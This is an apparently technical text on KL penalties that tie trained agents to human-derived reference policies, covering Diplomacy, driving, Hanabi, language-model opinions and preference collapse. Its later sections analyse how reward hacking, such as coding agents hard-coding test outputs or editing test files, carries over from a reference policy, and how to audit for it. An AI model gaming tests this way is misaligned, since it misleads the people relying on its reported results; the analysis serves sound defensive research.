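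For most turns, the set of weights was 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, each equally likely, and the agent itself played with 0.0001. Suppose people choose one order 100 times as often as another, but the rare order has an expected score 0.01 higher. Players with a weight of 0.1 then choose the rare order 1 per cent of the time, those with 0.01 choose it 3 per cent of the time, and those with the two smaller weights almost always choose it. The agent therefore expects another player to choose the rare order about half the time, but almost always chooses it itself. On the first turn, the researchers used larger weights to make the agent's openings more varied and closer to human ones.

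They used this search to train two agents, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low. In training, Diplodocus-High used types with weights of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low used types with weights of 0.0001 and 0.1. The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous, and the people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. A player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of the squares for all players, so the average across seven players is about 14 per cent.

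| Agent | Human data in training | Average score over 50 games (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty towards cloned policy, weights 0.01 and 0.1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty towards cloned policy, weights 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | Trained against clones, no penalty on its own play | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo among the 43 players with at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The gap between their scores is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too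 early.

Other evidence favours the penalty more clearly. In games among a varied population of agents, the two Diplodocus agents scored 29 and 28 per cent and BRBot 18 per cent, each with a standard error of 1 point. BRBot had learned to play against clones, which blunder more often than people do. Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which, and all picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

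### Driving with half an hour of human data

Drivers want to reach their own destinations, but they depend on one another to follow shared conventions. Designers can try to write these conventions into the reward. GIGAFLOW, a self-play system from 2025, produced naturalistic and cautious driving without human demonstrations. According to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms, as well as randomised training conditions.

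Their own reward gives the agent 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Everything else about how to drive has to come from the KL penalty. They cloned reference policies from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving by expert human drivers in Waymo's vehicles. They then trained an agent from scratch by self-play, with the KL penalty in the reverse order (from the reference policy to the agent) and a weight of 0.075. Training covered 20 billion steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

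To approximate human traffic, the researchers replayed recorded scenes and let the agent control one car while all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it. The table shows the results on 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on.

| Human data for the reference policy | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
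|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

A penalty based on half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions to a third of their former rate. For comparison, SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving and then fine-tuned in simulation, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 per cent. With the penalty, 2 per cent of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 23 per cent without it.

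The reference policy drove poorly. When clones trained on 30 minutes of data controlled all the cars in a scene, only 28 per cent reached their destinations without colliding or leaving the road. Among agents trained with a penalty for diverging from that clone, 97 per cent did so. The reward corrected much of the clone's poor driving, but the agents still kept some of its human habits because of the penalty.

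One of those habits was not hurrying. Episodes lasted 38 steps on average without the penalty and 64 with it. Nothing in the reward explicitly favoured speed, but training discounted later rewards by 1 per cent per step, as is common in reinforcement learning, so arriving after 38 steps instead of 64 was worth about 0.16 more on a reward of 1. This gave agents a reason to hurry rather than drive normally. With the penalty, agents kept longer following distances, gave way at junctions and stopped cutting in. Their average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres.

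The table also shows that, with 10 minutes of data, total collisions rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent even though at-fault collisions fell. Collisions that were not the agent's fault (the difference between the two columns) rose from 0.6 to 2.5 per cent. Replayed cars can't brake, so they may run into an agent that drives more slowly than the person it replaced. Some of these collisions would not happen with real drivers, but a car that stops where nobody expects it to can also cause a real crash.

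With the penalty, the agent left the road more often at every amount of data. If few scenes contained both a collision and a road departure, about 3.3 per cent of scenes had one or the other without a penalty, and about 3.4 per cent did with 30 minutes of data. So 30 minutes of data mainly changed which failures occurred, replacing collisions that the agent caused with less severe collisions and road departures. With three hours of data, the total fell to 2.8 per cent.

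Replayed traffic can't respond to the agent, so it is a limited test of coordination. Cornelisse and colleagues also picked the 200 scenes in which the recorded vehicles' paths crossed most often, and ran them both with replayed traffic and with cars that reacted by following a simple rule for keeping their distance. In replayed traffic, a penalty based on 30 minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent. With the reacting cars, it reduced them from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while a penalty based on three hours of data gave a rate of 3.6 per cent, which is within the margin of error of the rate without a penalty. The researchers have not tested the agents on a road, and they say how far the results carry over is still an open question.

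The half-hour figure also excludes some of the human data. The training scenes took their road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recordings. When the scenes came from only 10 recordings, the at-fault rate was 14 per cent with or without the penalty. Maps and starting positions are easier to collect than demonstrations, but a designer still needs many varied ones.

An earlier experiment supports the basic result. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) also used 30 minutes of demonstrations, but with a slower simulator and only 200 training scenes. On unseen scenes with replayed human traffic, the penalty reduced the collision rate from 27.3 to 14.7 per cent. When the agents drove among copies of themselves, the rate fell only from 8.9 to 6.4 per cent. The penalty thus helped more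 with human traffic, as one would expect if it taught the agents human conventions as well as general competence. Road departures rose in this experiment too, from 7.0 to 9.3 per cent with replayed traffic.

SPACeR (2025), a self-play system that used SMART as its reference policy, also produced human-like driving. But Cornelisse and colleagues note that it replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training. This makes it hard to tell how much the agents learned from the penalty and how much from these recordings.

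### What human data adds in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to work out which cards to play. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores 0. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents can average 24.61 when playing with one another, but their specialised conventions fail with unfamiliar partners.

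A designer can use human data without a KL penalty by training a model to imitate human players, then training the agent with that model as its partner. Keeping to human conventions then earns more reward, because the partner follows them. BRBot learned Diplomacy this way. But the model may respond strangely to moves that people never make, and the agent can learn to exploit those responses.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested whether a penalty helps with this. They cloned a policy from about 235,000 online games, then trained their agent, piKL3, under a small penalty for departing from it. The agent's training partners were models of human players, built with piKL, that were stronger and more varied than the clone. During play, piKL3 also searched ahead to avoid serious errors. They compared it with an agent that trained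 with the plain clone as its partner and had no penalty.

In one experiment, 56 people of mixed ability each played with both agents and with a human expert they didn't know. They averaged 17.2 with piKL3, 16.7 with the simpler agent and 14.5 with the expert. The difference between the two agents was well within the margin of error. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with the agents. They averaged 22.2 over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.2 over 111 games with the simpler agent, and scored perfectly in 32 per cent of games with piKL3 and 23 per cent with the simpler agent. Both differences favour piKL3, but neither meets the usual standard of significance (p = 0.097 for the average and 0.058 for perfect games).

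Having human data seems to matter more than how an agent uses it. Hu and colleagues report that agents trained without human data scored around 16 in Hanabi with a cloned partner, whereas both of their own agents scored around 23. They don't consider the comparison fair, because only their agents had trained on human data, but it is the relevant comparison for a designer deciding whether to collect such data. The seven-point gap suggests that self-play is unlikely to find some of Hanabi's conventions.

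Dizdarević and colleagues have since made such comparisons easier to repeat. They built stand-ins for human partners by cloning policies from more than 147,000 games and improving them by self-play under a KL penalty. These stand-ins play better than the plain clones and remain human-like. Researchers can test an agent with them online but receive only 3,079 human games for the agent to learn from. The first agents the team tested included some trained without human data, some that used it, and the language model DeepSeek-R1. The results showed that the task is still very difficult for current methods.

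Good scores do not guarantee that people will like an agent as a partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that a team's final score in Hanabi only weakly predicted how much the human player liked the AI. If designers want a partner that people would choose to work with, the score is a proxy reward, even though it measures success in the game exactly.

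### Attempts to coordinate without human data

Researchers have looked for ways to make an agent compatible with people it has never observed. One of these, Other-Play, steers agents towards conventions that do not depend on arbitrary labels. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so a convention that gives "red" a special meaning would fail with a partner who had learned the same convention for another colour. But some human conventions are themselves arbitrary. In the narrow-road example, left and right are interchangeable, so the agent cannot work out from symmetry which side British drivers use.

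Fictitious Co-Play relies on a variety of partners instead. It trains many self-play agents from different random starting points and keeps copies from early, middle and late in training to represent different levels of skill. It then trains a final agent to cooperate with all of them. The final agent has to adapt because it isn't told which partner it will get. This works to the extent that the population includes partners that behave like people.

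Much of the evidence on these methods comes from simplified versions of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. In a study with 60 people, Carroll and colleagues found that an agent trained as the partner of a model cloned from human play scored significantly higher than agents trained only with other agents. It did better in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

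The benefit was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. Carroll and colleagues also suggested that self-play might do better if a single agent had to learn to work in many kitchens, since it would need more general ways of coordinating.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. In a simple task where two agents must meet at one of two goals, self-play across many layouts did not stop the agents from forming private conventions. With unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar layouts, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied population of partners. The researchers then trained an agent with both varied layouts and varied partners and tested it in Overcooked with 73 people. It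 scored significantly higher than five other agents, including one trained by Fictitious Co-Play, even though four of the five had trained on the two test kitchens and it had not. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

None of those rival methods had learned from human data, so the experiment does not show that the new method can replace such data. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports successful coordination in an Overcooked study with 40 people. Agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in the participants' experience.

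Overcooked may also be unusually favourable to these methods. A person can see which way an agent is going and adjust within seconds, and a collision only wastes time. But drivers may meet only once and have no time to learn each other's habits. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that methods that use no human data had not yet proved competitive with people in large collaborative environments. The newer Overcooked studies don't show otherwise, because their kitchens are small.

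### Checking for conventions before collecting data

Before collecting any demonstrations, a designer can look for competing conventions by training several agents from different random starting points and pairing them with one another. If each agent does well with copies of itself but badly with the others, the reward allows several conventions, and an agent trained by self-play will match the human convention only by luck.

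A good result in this test is less informative, because separately trained agents may share a habit that people lack, such as the hurry that discounting encouraged in the driving agents. They would then work well together and still fail with people. Pairing the agents with a cloned human model, or placing them in recorded traffic, can reveal such a habit. Both require some human data, though the driving results suggest that a few hours of it may be enough for a first check.

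## Choosing the reference policy and checking what values it carries

A reference policy cloned from people can keep an agent's behaviour recognisably human and still let it behave badly. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident in 2019 while training GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a positive tone. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded most for the text that people liked least. Such an error usually produces incoherent text, presumably because the penalty is part of the reward, and reversing the total rewards the model for leaving the reference policy. But the same bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, so the two reversals cancelled and the penalty still kept the model close to the reference policy.

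Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit continuations. The model soon wrote only such continuations, in natural English, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the same project, gives the same account and describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

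With the reward reversed, the optimal policy is π_ref(a) exp(−r(a)/β) / Z, which differs from the usual formula only in the sign of the exponent. The penalty still kept the model away from gibberish, because gibberish is extremely improbable under a model trained on novels. Explicit scenes are uncommon under that model, but far more probable than gibberish. If one continuation in a thousand were explicit, a model that wrote only explicit continuations would incur a penalty of 6.9 nats, less than the 8 nats Ziegler and colleagues allowed their models in another experiment.

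### Competence, convention and values

A reference policy may carry competence, conventions and values. Competence is the ability to do the task at all, such as writing grammatical sentences or staying on the road. Conventions include which side of the road to use. Values are what people treat as better or worse, such as how much room a driver should leave a cyclist.

Competence, conventions and values all enter the penalty as probabilities. A 3-nat departure receives the same penalty whether the agent wanders out of its lane, keeps right in Britain or squeezes past a cyclist. Designers therefore can't use β to protect the reference policy's competence while discarding its values. They also tend to notice problems with each at different times. Incompetence is obvious in the first few samples, and a wrong convention shows up when the agent meets people, but a fluent model with bad values may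 look fine until somebody raises a subject that reveals them.

Values can also enter as habits that nobody would defend. If a tenth of the recorded drivers pass cyclists too closely, and the reward counts only collisions, the optimal agent will pass too closely about as often as the recorded drivers did overall, provided that the close passes don't cause collisions.

### The main candidates

The usual choices differ in whose behaviour they import.

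| Reference policy | Whose behaviour it copies | Skill at the task | Errors and habits it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | Everyone who wrote the training text | Mixed, often poor | Common falsehoods, majority opinions and styles |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | Whoever wrote the demonstrations | Better | The writers' mistakes and opinions |
| Clone of selected experts | A chosen group of skilled people | High in familiar situations | The group's habits, with few examples of recovery from mistakes |
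| Earlier checkpoint of the agent | The original reference policy, altered by earlier rewards | Often the highest | Any reward hacking the agent has already learned |

For language models, the supervised option became the common choice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired labellers to write demonstrations of good answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on those demonstrations. A KL penalty for diverging from such a model pulls the agent towards the labellers' idea of a good answer rather than the general public's.

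Selecting experts raises the skill level, as it did for AlphaStar, but it doesn't screen their other habits. For example, the most skilled drivers in a dataset may also be the fastest.

An earlier checkpoint is a convenient reference policy when a team resumes training or updates a released model. Suppose that the original reference policy used some hack once in a thousand attempts, and that earlier training raised this to half of all attempts. A policy that never used the hack would have a KL divergence of 0.001 nats from the original policy and 0.7 nats from the checkpoint. Penalizing divergence from the checkpoint would therefore discourage the agent from dropping a habit that no human demonstrator had.

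Ziegler and colleagues compared two of these options when they trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They started either from the raw model or from one already trained on human-written summaries. Their method penalises departures from the starting model, so changing the starting model also changed the reference policy. The researchers themselves judged the accuracy of 30 summaries of each type.

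| Model | Sentences copied from Reddit posts | Sentences copied from news articles | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Raw GPT-2, then reinforcement learning | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised model, then reinforcement learning | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

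The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Reinforcement learning from the raw model produced a system that copied sentences and was therefore usually accurate. When training started from the supervised model instead, the system mostly wrote its own sentences, as the human summarisers had, and kept most of the supervised model's errors, such as swapping people's names.

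The labellers and the researchers disagreed about which result was better. The labellers preferred the copying model, and chose its summaries over the human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news. The researchers thought the human summaries captured the overall message better. OpenAI suggests that the labellers wanted to work fast and had found copied summaries quick to approve.

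The comparison also shows that a reference policy's habits can be a poor guide to those of the trained agent. On Reddit posts, the two starting models copied about equally often, but after training one had risen from 4 to 71 per cent and the other only from 3 to 6 per cent. Labellers rewarded copying, so the starting rate alone could not determine the final rate. The experiment changed the starting point and the reference policy together, so it can't show which of them held the supervised model back.

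### When a language model acquires its opinions

For a chatbot, the relevant values include the positions it takes on contested subjects. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced how these positions change after pretraining. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and found 92 per cent agreement with human judgement.

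Supervised fine-tuning had large, early effects that depended on the dataset. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and 72 per cent of the relevant answers in it were neutral. In Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, 67 per cent were supportive. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share approached its peak within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15.

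These datasets were compiled mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but models trained on them also learn the opinions they contain. Those opinions are not purely human in either dataset. A designer who fine-tunes on WildChat and then penalises departures from the resulting policy is partly training the agent to be as cautious as GPT-3.5.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models further on two standard preference datasets. One of their methods was PPO with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model. They describe the resulting changes in opinion as minimal. That description fits abortion, where support rose by 5 points under PPO on one of the datasets, but not climate change, where it rose by 20 points, about half the size of WildChat's effect on immigration.

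The penalty is only one possible reason for the stability. In the standard comparisons, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in style, so changing the positions a model expressed would have earned it little extra reward. To test this explanation, the researchers generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones.

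Even with this contrast, PPO barely changed the small Llama model's stance on immigration. Support changed by 0 points when the data favoured support and by −2 when the data favoured opposition. Lowering β allowed larger shifts, which is good evidence that the penalty was limiting the change. Under the formula for the optimal policy, either the reward difference between the two positions was small compared with β, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

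Other methods behaved differently on the same data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but still measures its probabilities relative to a reference policy. It strongly amplified the preferred position if the fine-tuned model already leaned towards it, and otherwise moved the model only partway. SimPO has no reference policy, yet it raised support by only 15 points even when the model already leaned towards the preferred position. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to a rule in SimPO that weakens the training signal once the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin. A model can therefore keep its old opinions without a KL penalty, so a designer who sees them persist shouldn't assume that the reference policy is responsible.

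The same pattern may extend beyond opinions. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that supervised fine-tuning also largely determines how safely a model behaves. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so a designer can't learn from their results what values a model has before fine-tuning.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, describes two ways to reduce dependence on a single reference model in methods like DPO. One is to drop the reference model, as SimPO does, and the other is to average over several. Averaging should dilute a habit that only one of them has. If one model evades a question 10 per cent of the time and another never does, an equal mixture evades it 5 per cent of the time. But averaging doesn't remove a habit they all share, and models fine-tuned on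 one another's answers are likely to share many.

### How minority preferences disappear

A model may also reproduce the most common opinion and drop the less common ones. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues (2023) that language models often put more than 99 per cent of the probability on the dominant view. This skew could come from the training text, the labellers or the reward model. Xiao and colleagues argue that the KL penalty would also cause a skew, even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly.

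Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer apples to oranges. A Bradley-Terry reward model, the usual kind, represents this as a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing apples over oranges by 7/3.

| Reference policy recommends apples | Optimal policy recommends apples |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 70% |
| 80% | 90% |
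| 20% | 37% |
| 70% | 84% |

Only the first row matches what people want. In the second, the reference policy exaggerates the majority view, and in the third, it overturns that view. The last row is the least obvious because its reference policy already has exactly the right proportions. The reward then applies the same preference again, so the preference affects the final model twice.

Changing β does not solve the problem, because a lighter penalty makes the policy favour the majority's answer instead of whatever the reference policy favours. At β = 0.1, the reward alone multiplies the odds by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, and oranges almost disappear. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer every time, even if the preference is only 51 to 49.

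In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference policy gives one answer a probability of almost zero, and the trained model will almost never produce it, however many people want it. To check for this in practice, they drew random pairs of answers from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly.

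This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares particular strings of words, and a model can express one opinion in many ways. The probability of a text falls roughly exponentially with its length, so a short answer can be thousands of times more likely than a long one that makes the same recommendation. Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest length as a possible cause. To show that a minority view had disappeared, they would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that express it, as a study of opinions does when it classifies answers by position.

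Their remedy is more useful for designers than the measurement, because it separates competence from values. They replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus for answers that the reference model considers plausible, and keep the penalty for the rest. The reference policy still determines what counts as normal language, but the reward model alone sets the proportions among normal answers. This reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 nats for OPT-1.3B.

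One drawback was that the average answer grew from 131 to 256 tokens in one setting. The method also makes the policy's values depend on the reward model, whose labellers may be no more representative than the people who wrote the demonstrations. And a designer has to decide whether matching people's preferences is the right aim. It makes sense for a restaurant choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat one, the example Xiao and colleagues use, but not for a question with a correct answer.

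### Bad habits that earn full reward

Reward hacking can pass from the reference policy to the agent in the same way. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. On one task, its reference policy solves the problem 30 per cent of the time, passes by a hack 10 per cent of the time and fails 60 per cent of the time. The hack might be a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

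Honest solutions and hacks earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps them in the same three-to-one ratio as the reference policy. As β falls, failures become rarer, and honest solutions and hacks both become more common.

| Policy | Honest pass | Hack | Failure | Hacks as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 25% |
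| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 25% |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 74% | 25% | 1% | 25% |

The total rate of hacking rises from 10 towards 25 per cent. Raising β would reduce hacking, but only by making the agent fail more often. Someone who monitored only the total rate might conclude that reinforcement learning had taught the agent to cheat, and raise β for that reason.

Li and colleagues prove this for every β above zero, but they point out that the rule applies to each task separately, so the share of passes that are hacks can still change when calculated over all tasks. For example, a reference policy might pass an easy task honestly 90 per cent of the time and never hack it, and pass a hard task honestly 5 per cent of the time and by hacking another 5 per cent. Hacks would then make up 5 per cent of all passes. If training made the agent pass both tasks every time, hacks would make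 up 25 per cent, although the ratio of hacks to honest passes would not have changed on either task. In their experiment, this effect alone would raise the overall share by about 6 percentage points.

Without a penalty, shared network weights can make training depart from the rule, as they did in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments. With GRPO, a widely used method that scores each sampled answer against others to the same problem, the hack share again fell when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, but it rose by 66 percentage points when all the problems accepted the same one. The share grew rather than shrank once roughly a quarter of the problems had a wrong answer in common.

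Another set of runs included a KL penalty in the case where each problem had its own wrong answer. As β rose to 0.3, the hack share returned to its level in the reference policy, as the theory predicts. This made the results worse, because training without the penalty had almost eliminated the hacks. Accuracy was 82 per cent with the penalty, compared with 98 per cent without it. Even if the agent had passed every problem, keeping the original hack share would have limited its accuracy to about 87 per cent. The penalty is useful here only if the hack share is lower in the reference policy than it would be after training without the penalty.

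These results come from a network with about 100,000 parameters and wrong answers that the researchers planted. For larger models, the evidence on whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking is divided. *When the reward suite is leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that most of the wrong programs a trained model wrote had already appeared in its base model's output. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports that training amplified hacking from a trace in the earlier data. Li and colleagues, who cite both papers, suggest that the results differ because the flaws in Zhang's tests were specific to each task, whereas the hack in *Countdown-Code*, editing the test file, worked on every task. They have not tested this explanation on either model.

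### Auditing a reference policy

The equal-reward rule suggests a way to check a reference policy before training. The first step is to list behaviours that earn the same reward. Designers can sample many attempts at a task from the reference policy, keep those with the highest reward and look at how they differ. For a coding agent, two programs that pass the same tests may differ in whether they hard-code the answers, delete unrelated files, copy somebody else's code or leave a security hole. If a difference doesn't affect the test results, the reference policy will determine which behaviour the agent favours. For a chatbot, designers can classify answers by position, as Bhatia and colleagues did, and compare the reward model's scores for each position.

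Next, they need to estimate how common each behaviour is among the successful attempts. The rate among all attempts is misleading. In the coding example it is 10 per cent, but the trained agent's rate will be nearer 25. They also need a separate estimate for each task, or at least for each group of tasks with similar pass rates, because hacks on hard tasks barely affect an overall average, yet their share grows most during training.

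Hard tasks also take the most attempts to audit. If none of 300 successful attempts shows a certain behaviour, a standard rule of thumb puts its true share of successes at probably below 1 per cent. Collecting 300 successes takes about 750 attempts at a pass rate of 40 per cent but about 300,000 at a pass rate of one in a thousand, so designers may have to wait for a partly trained agent that succeeds more often. Sampling will also miss behaviours that people never show but to which the network still gives a very small probability.

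The designers then have to decide whether they can accept each rate, which depends on how harmful the behaviour is and how many times the agent will run. A curt tone in 1 per cent of answers may not matter, but an agent that deletes a user's files in 1 per cent of its runs will do so about 10,000 times in a million runs.

If a behaviour is too common, changing β will not alter its share of successes. One option is to remove the behaviour from the demonstrations and clone the reference policy again. If this cut hacks from 10 to 1 per cent of attempts, and the attempts that would have been hacks failed instead, hacks would fall from 25 to about 3 per cent of successes.

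The other option is to change the reward so that the behaviours no longer earn the same amount. Even an imperfect check can do this. If inspectors catch one hack in ten and cancel its reward, the expected reward for hacking falls from 1 to 0.9. The hack share then drops from 25 per cent to 11 per cent at β = 0.1, and to 0.2 per cent at β = 0.02. Once the expected rewards differ, a lighter penalty makes the agent respond more strongly to the difference.

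Designers who can't fix every flaw in a check should look first for mistakes that the model already makes on many tasks. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed the same wrong answer from every problem, and the other removed a different one from each. After training without a KL penalty, accuracy was 99 per cent with the first repair and 91 per cent with the second. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap to 38 points. The agents scored at least 97 per cent on their own checks in every case, so the reward did not reveal the difference.

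For the same reason, designers should repeat the audit during training and compare each task's shares with those of the reference policy. If a behaviour that the reward was meant to be neutral about is becoming more common within individual tasks, either the reward favours it in some way they missed, or shared weights are spreading it from other tasks. Scoring matched pairs of outputs that differ only in that behaviour can help tell these apart, since a difference in scores shows that the reward is not neutral.

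## Choosing the form of the penalty

Two teams can use the same reference policy, reward and penalty weight and still train different agents, because "KL penalty" can refer to several formulas. The teams may put the two policies in a different order, compare them in different situations, or estimate the divergence in ways that push the agent toward different behaviour.

### The order of the two policies

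Papers usually call the penalty in the earlier examples, KL(π‖π_ref), reverse KL, and the opposite order, KL(π_ref‖π), forward KL. Reverse KL averages the log-ratio of the two policies over the actions the agent takes, while forward KL averages over the actions the reference policy takes.

Suppose the reference policy picks each of two actions half the time and never picks a third.

| Agent's probabilities | Agent-first penalty | Reference-first penalty |
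|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | Infinite | 0.11 nats |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 nats | Infinite |

The first agent has begun to use the third action, which makes its agent-first penalty infinite. Its reference-first penalty rises only because the second action has become slightly rarer. The second agent has given up one of the two human actions, which gives a penalty of ln 2 nats in the agent-first order and an infinite penalty in the reference-first order. The agent-first order therefore forbids what the reference policy never does, while the reference-first order requires the agent to keep doing everything the reference policy does. With real networks, the infinite penalties become finite. If the reference policy gave the third action a probability of one in a million, the first agent's agent-first penalty would be 1.06 nats.

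RLHF normally uses the agent-first order, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes as the traditional choice for language models. Cornelisse and colleagues used the reference-first order for their driving agents.

The two orders also lead to different optimal policies. In the reference-first order, the optimum satisfies r(a) + β π_ref(a)/π(a) = Λ for every action, where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the formula that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive:

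π∗(a) = β π_ref(a) / (Λ − r(a)), with Λ above the highest reward.

Applied to the driver behind the slow lorry, with the same human data and rewards as before, it gives these results.

| Manoeuvre | Reference | Agent-first, β = 0.1 | Reference-first, β = 0.1 | Agent-first, β = 0.02 | Reference-first, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
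| Overtake in the outer lane | 0.099 | 0.229 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Pass on the hard shoulder | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

At β = 0.1, switching from the agent-first to the reference-first order raises use of the hard shoulder from 0.6 to 45 per cent. The reference-first order penalises the agent for waiting less often than people do, and halving the time it spends waiting adds 0.9 ln 2, or 0.62 nats, to the penalty. The penalty hardly depends on what the agent does instead. If no human driver had used the hard shoulder, the reference-first agent would still use it 45 per cent of the time, whereas the agent-first agent would never use it. At β = 0.02, the reference-first agent still waits 9 per cent of the time and the agent-first agent only 2 per cent, because the reference-first order discourages the agent from abandoning common human behaviour.

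The same β therefore has different effects in the two orders. At β = 0.3, both orders keep use of the hard shoulder below 0.3 per cent, so a reference-first penalty can work well if β is large enough relative to the reward.

### What the order means for novelty

A designer who relies on the reference policy to rule out things people never do needs the agent-first penalty, KL(agent ‖ reference). The reference-first penalty, KL(reference ‖ agent), limits how often the agent does such things, but doesn't depend on which ones it does. If an agent does them a tenth of the time and otherwise chooses actions in the same proportions as people do, the penalty is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, whether the new behaviour is clever or dangerous, so only the reward distinguishes the two cases.

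This freedom is useful when the reward is reliable and the aim is discovery. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* describes a training method in which the reference-first order significantly outperformed the agent-first order. The 2025 paper attributes the difference to the softer penalty, which applies only when the policy discards tokens that are plausible under the reference. But the reference was a modified copy of the current policy, so the experiment doesn't show how either order would work with a reference learned from people.

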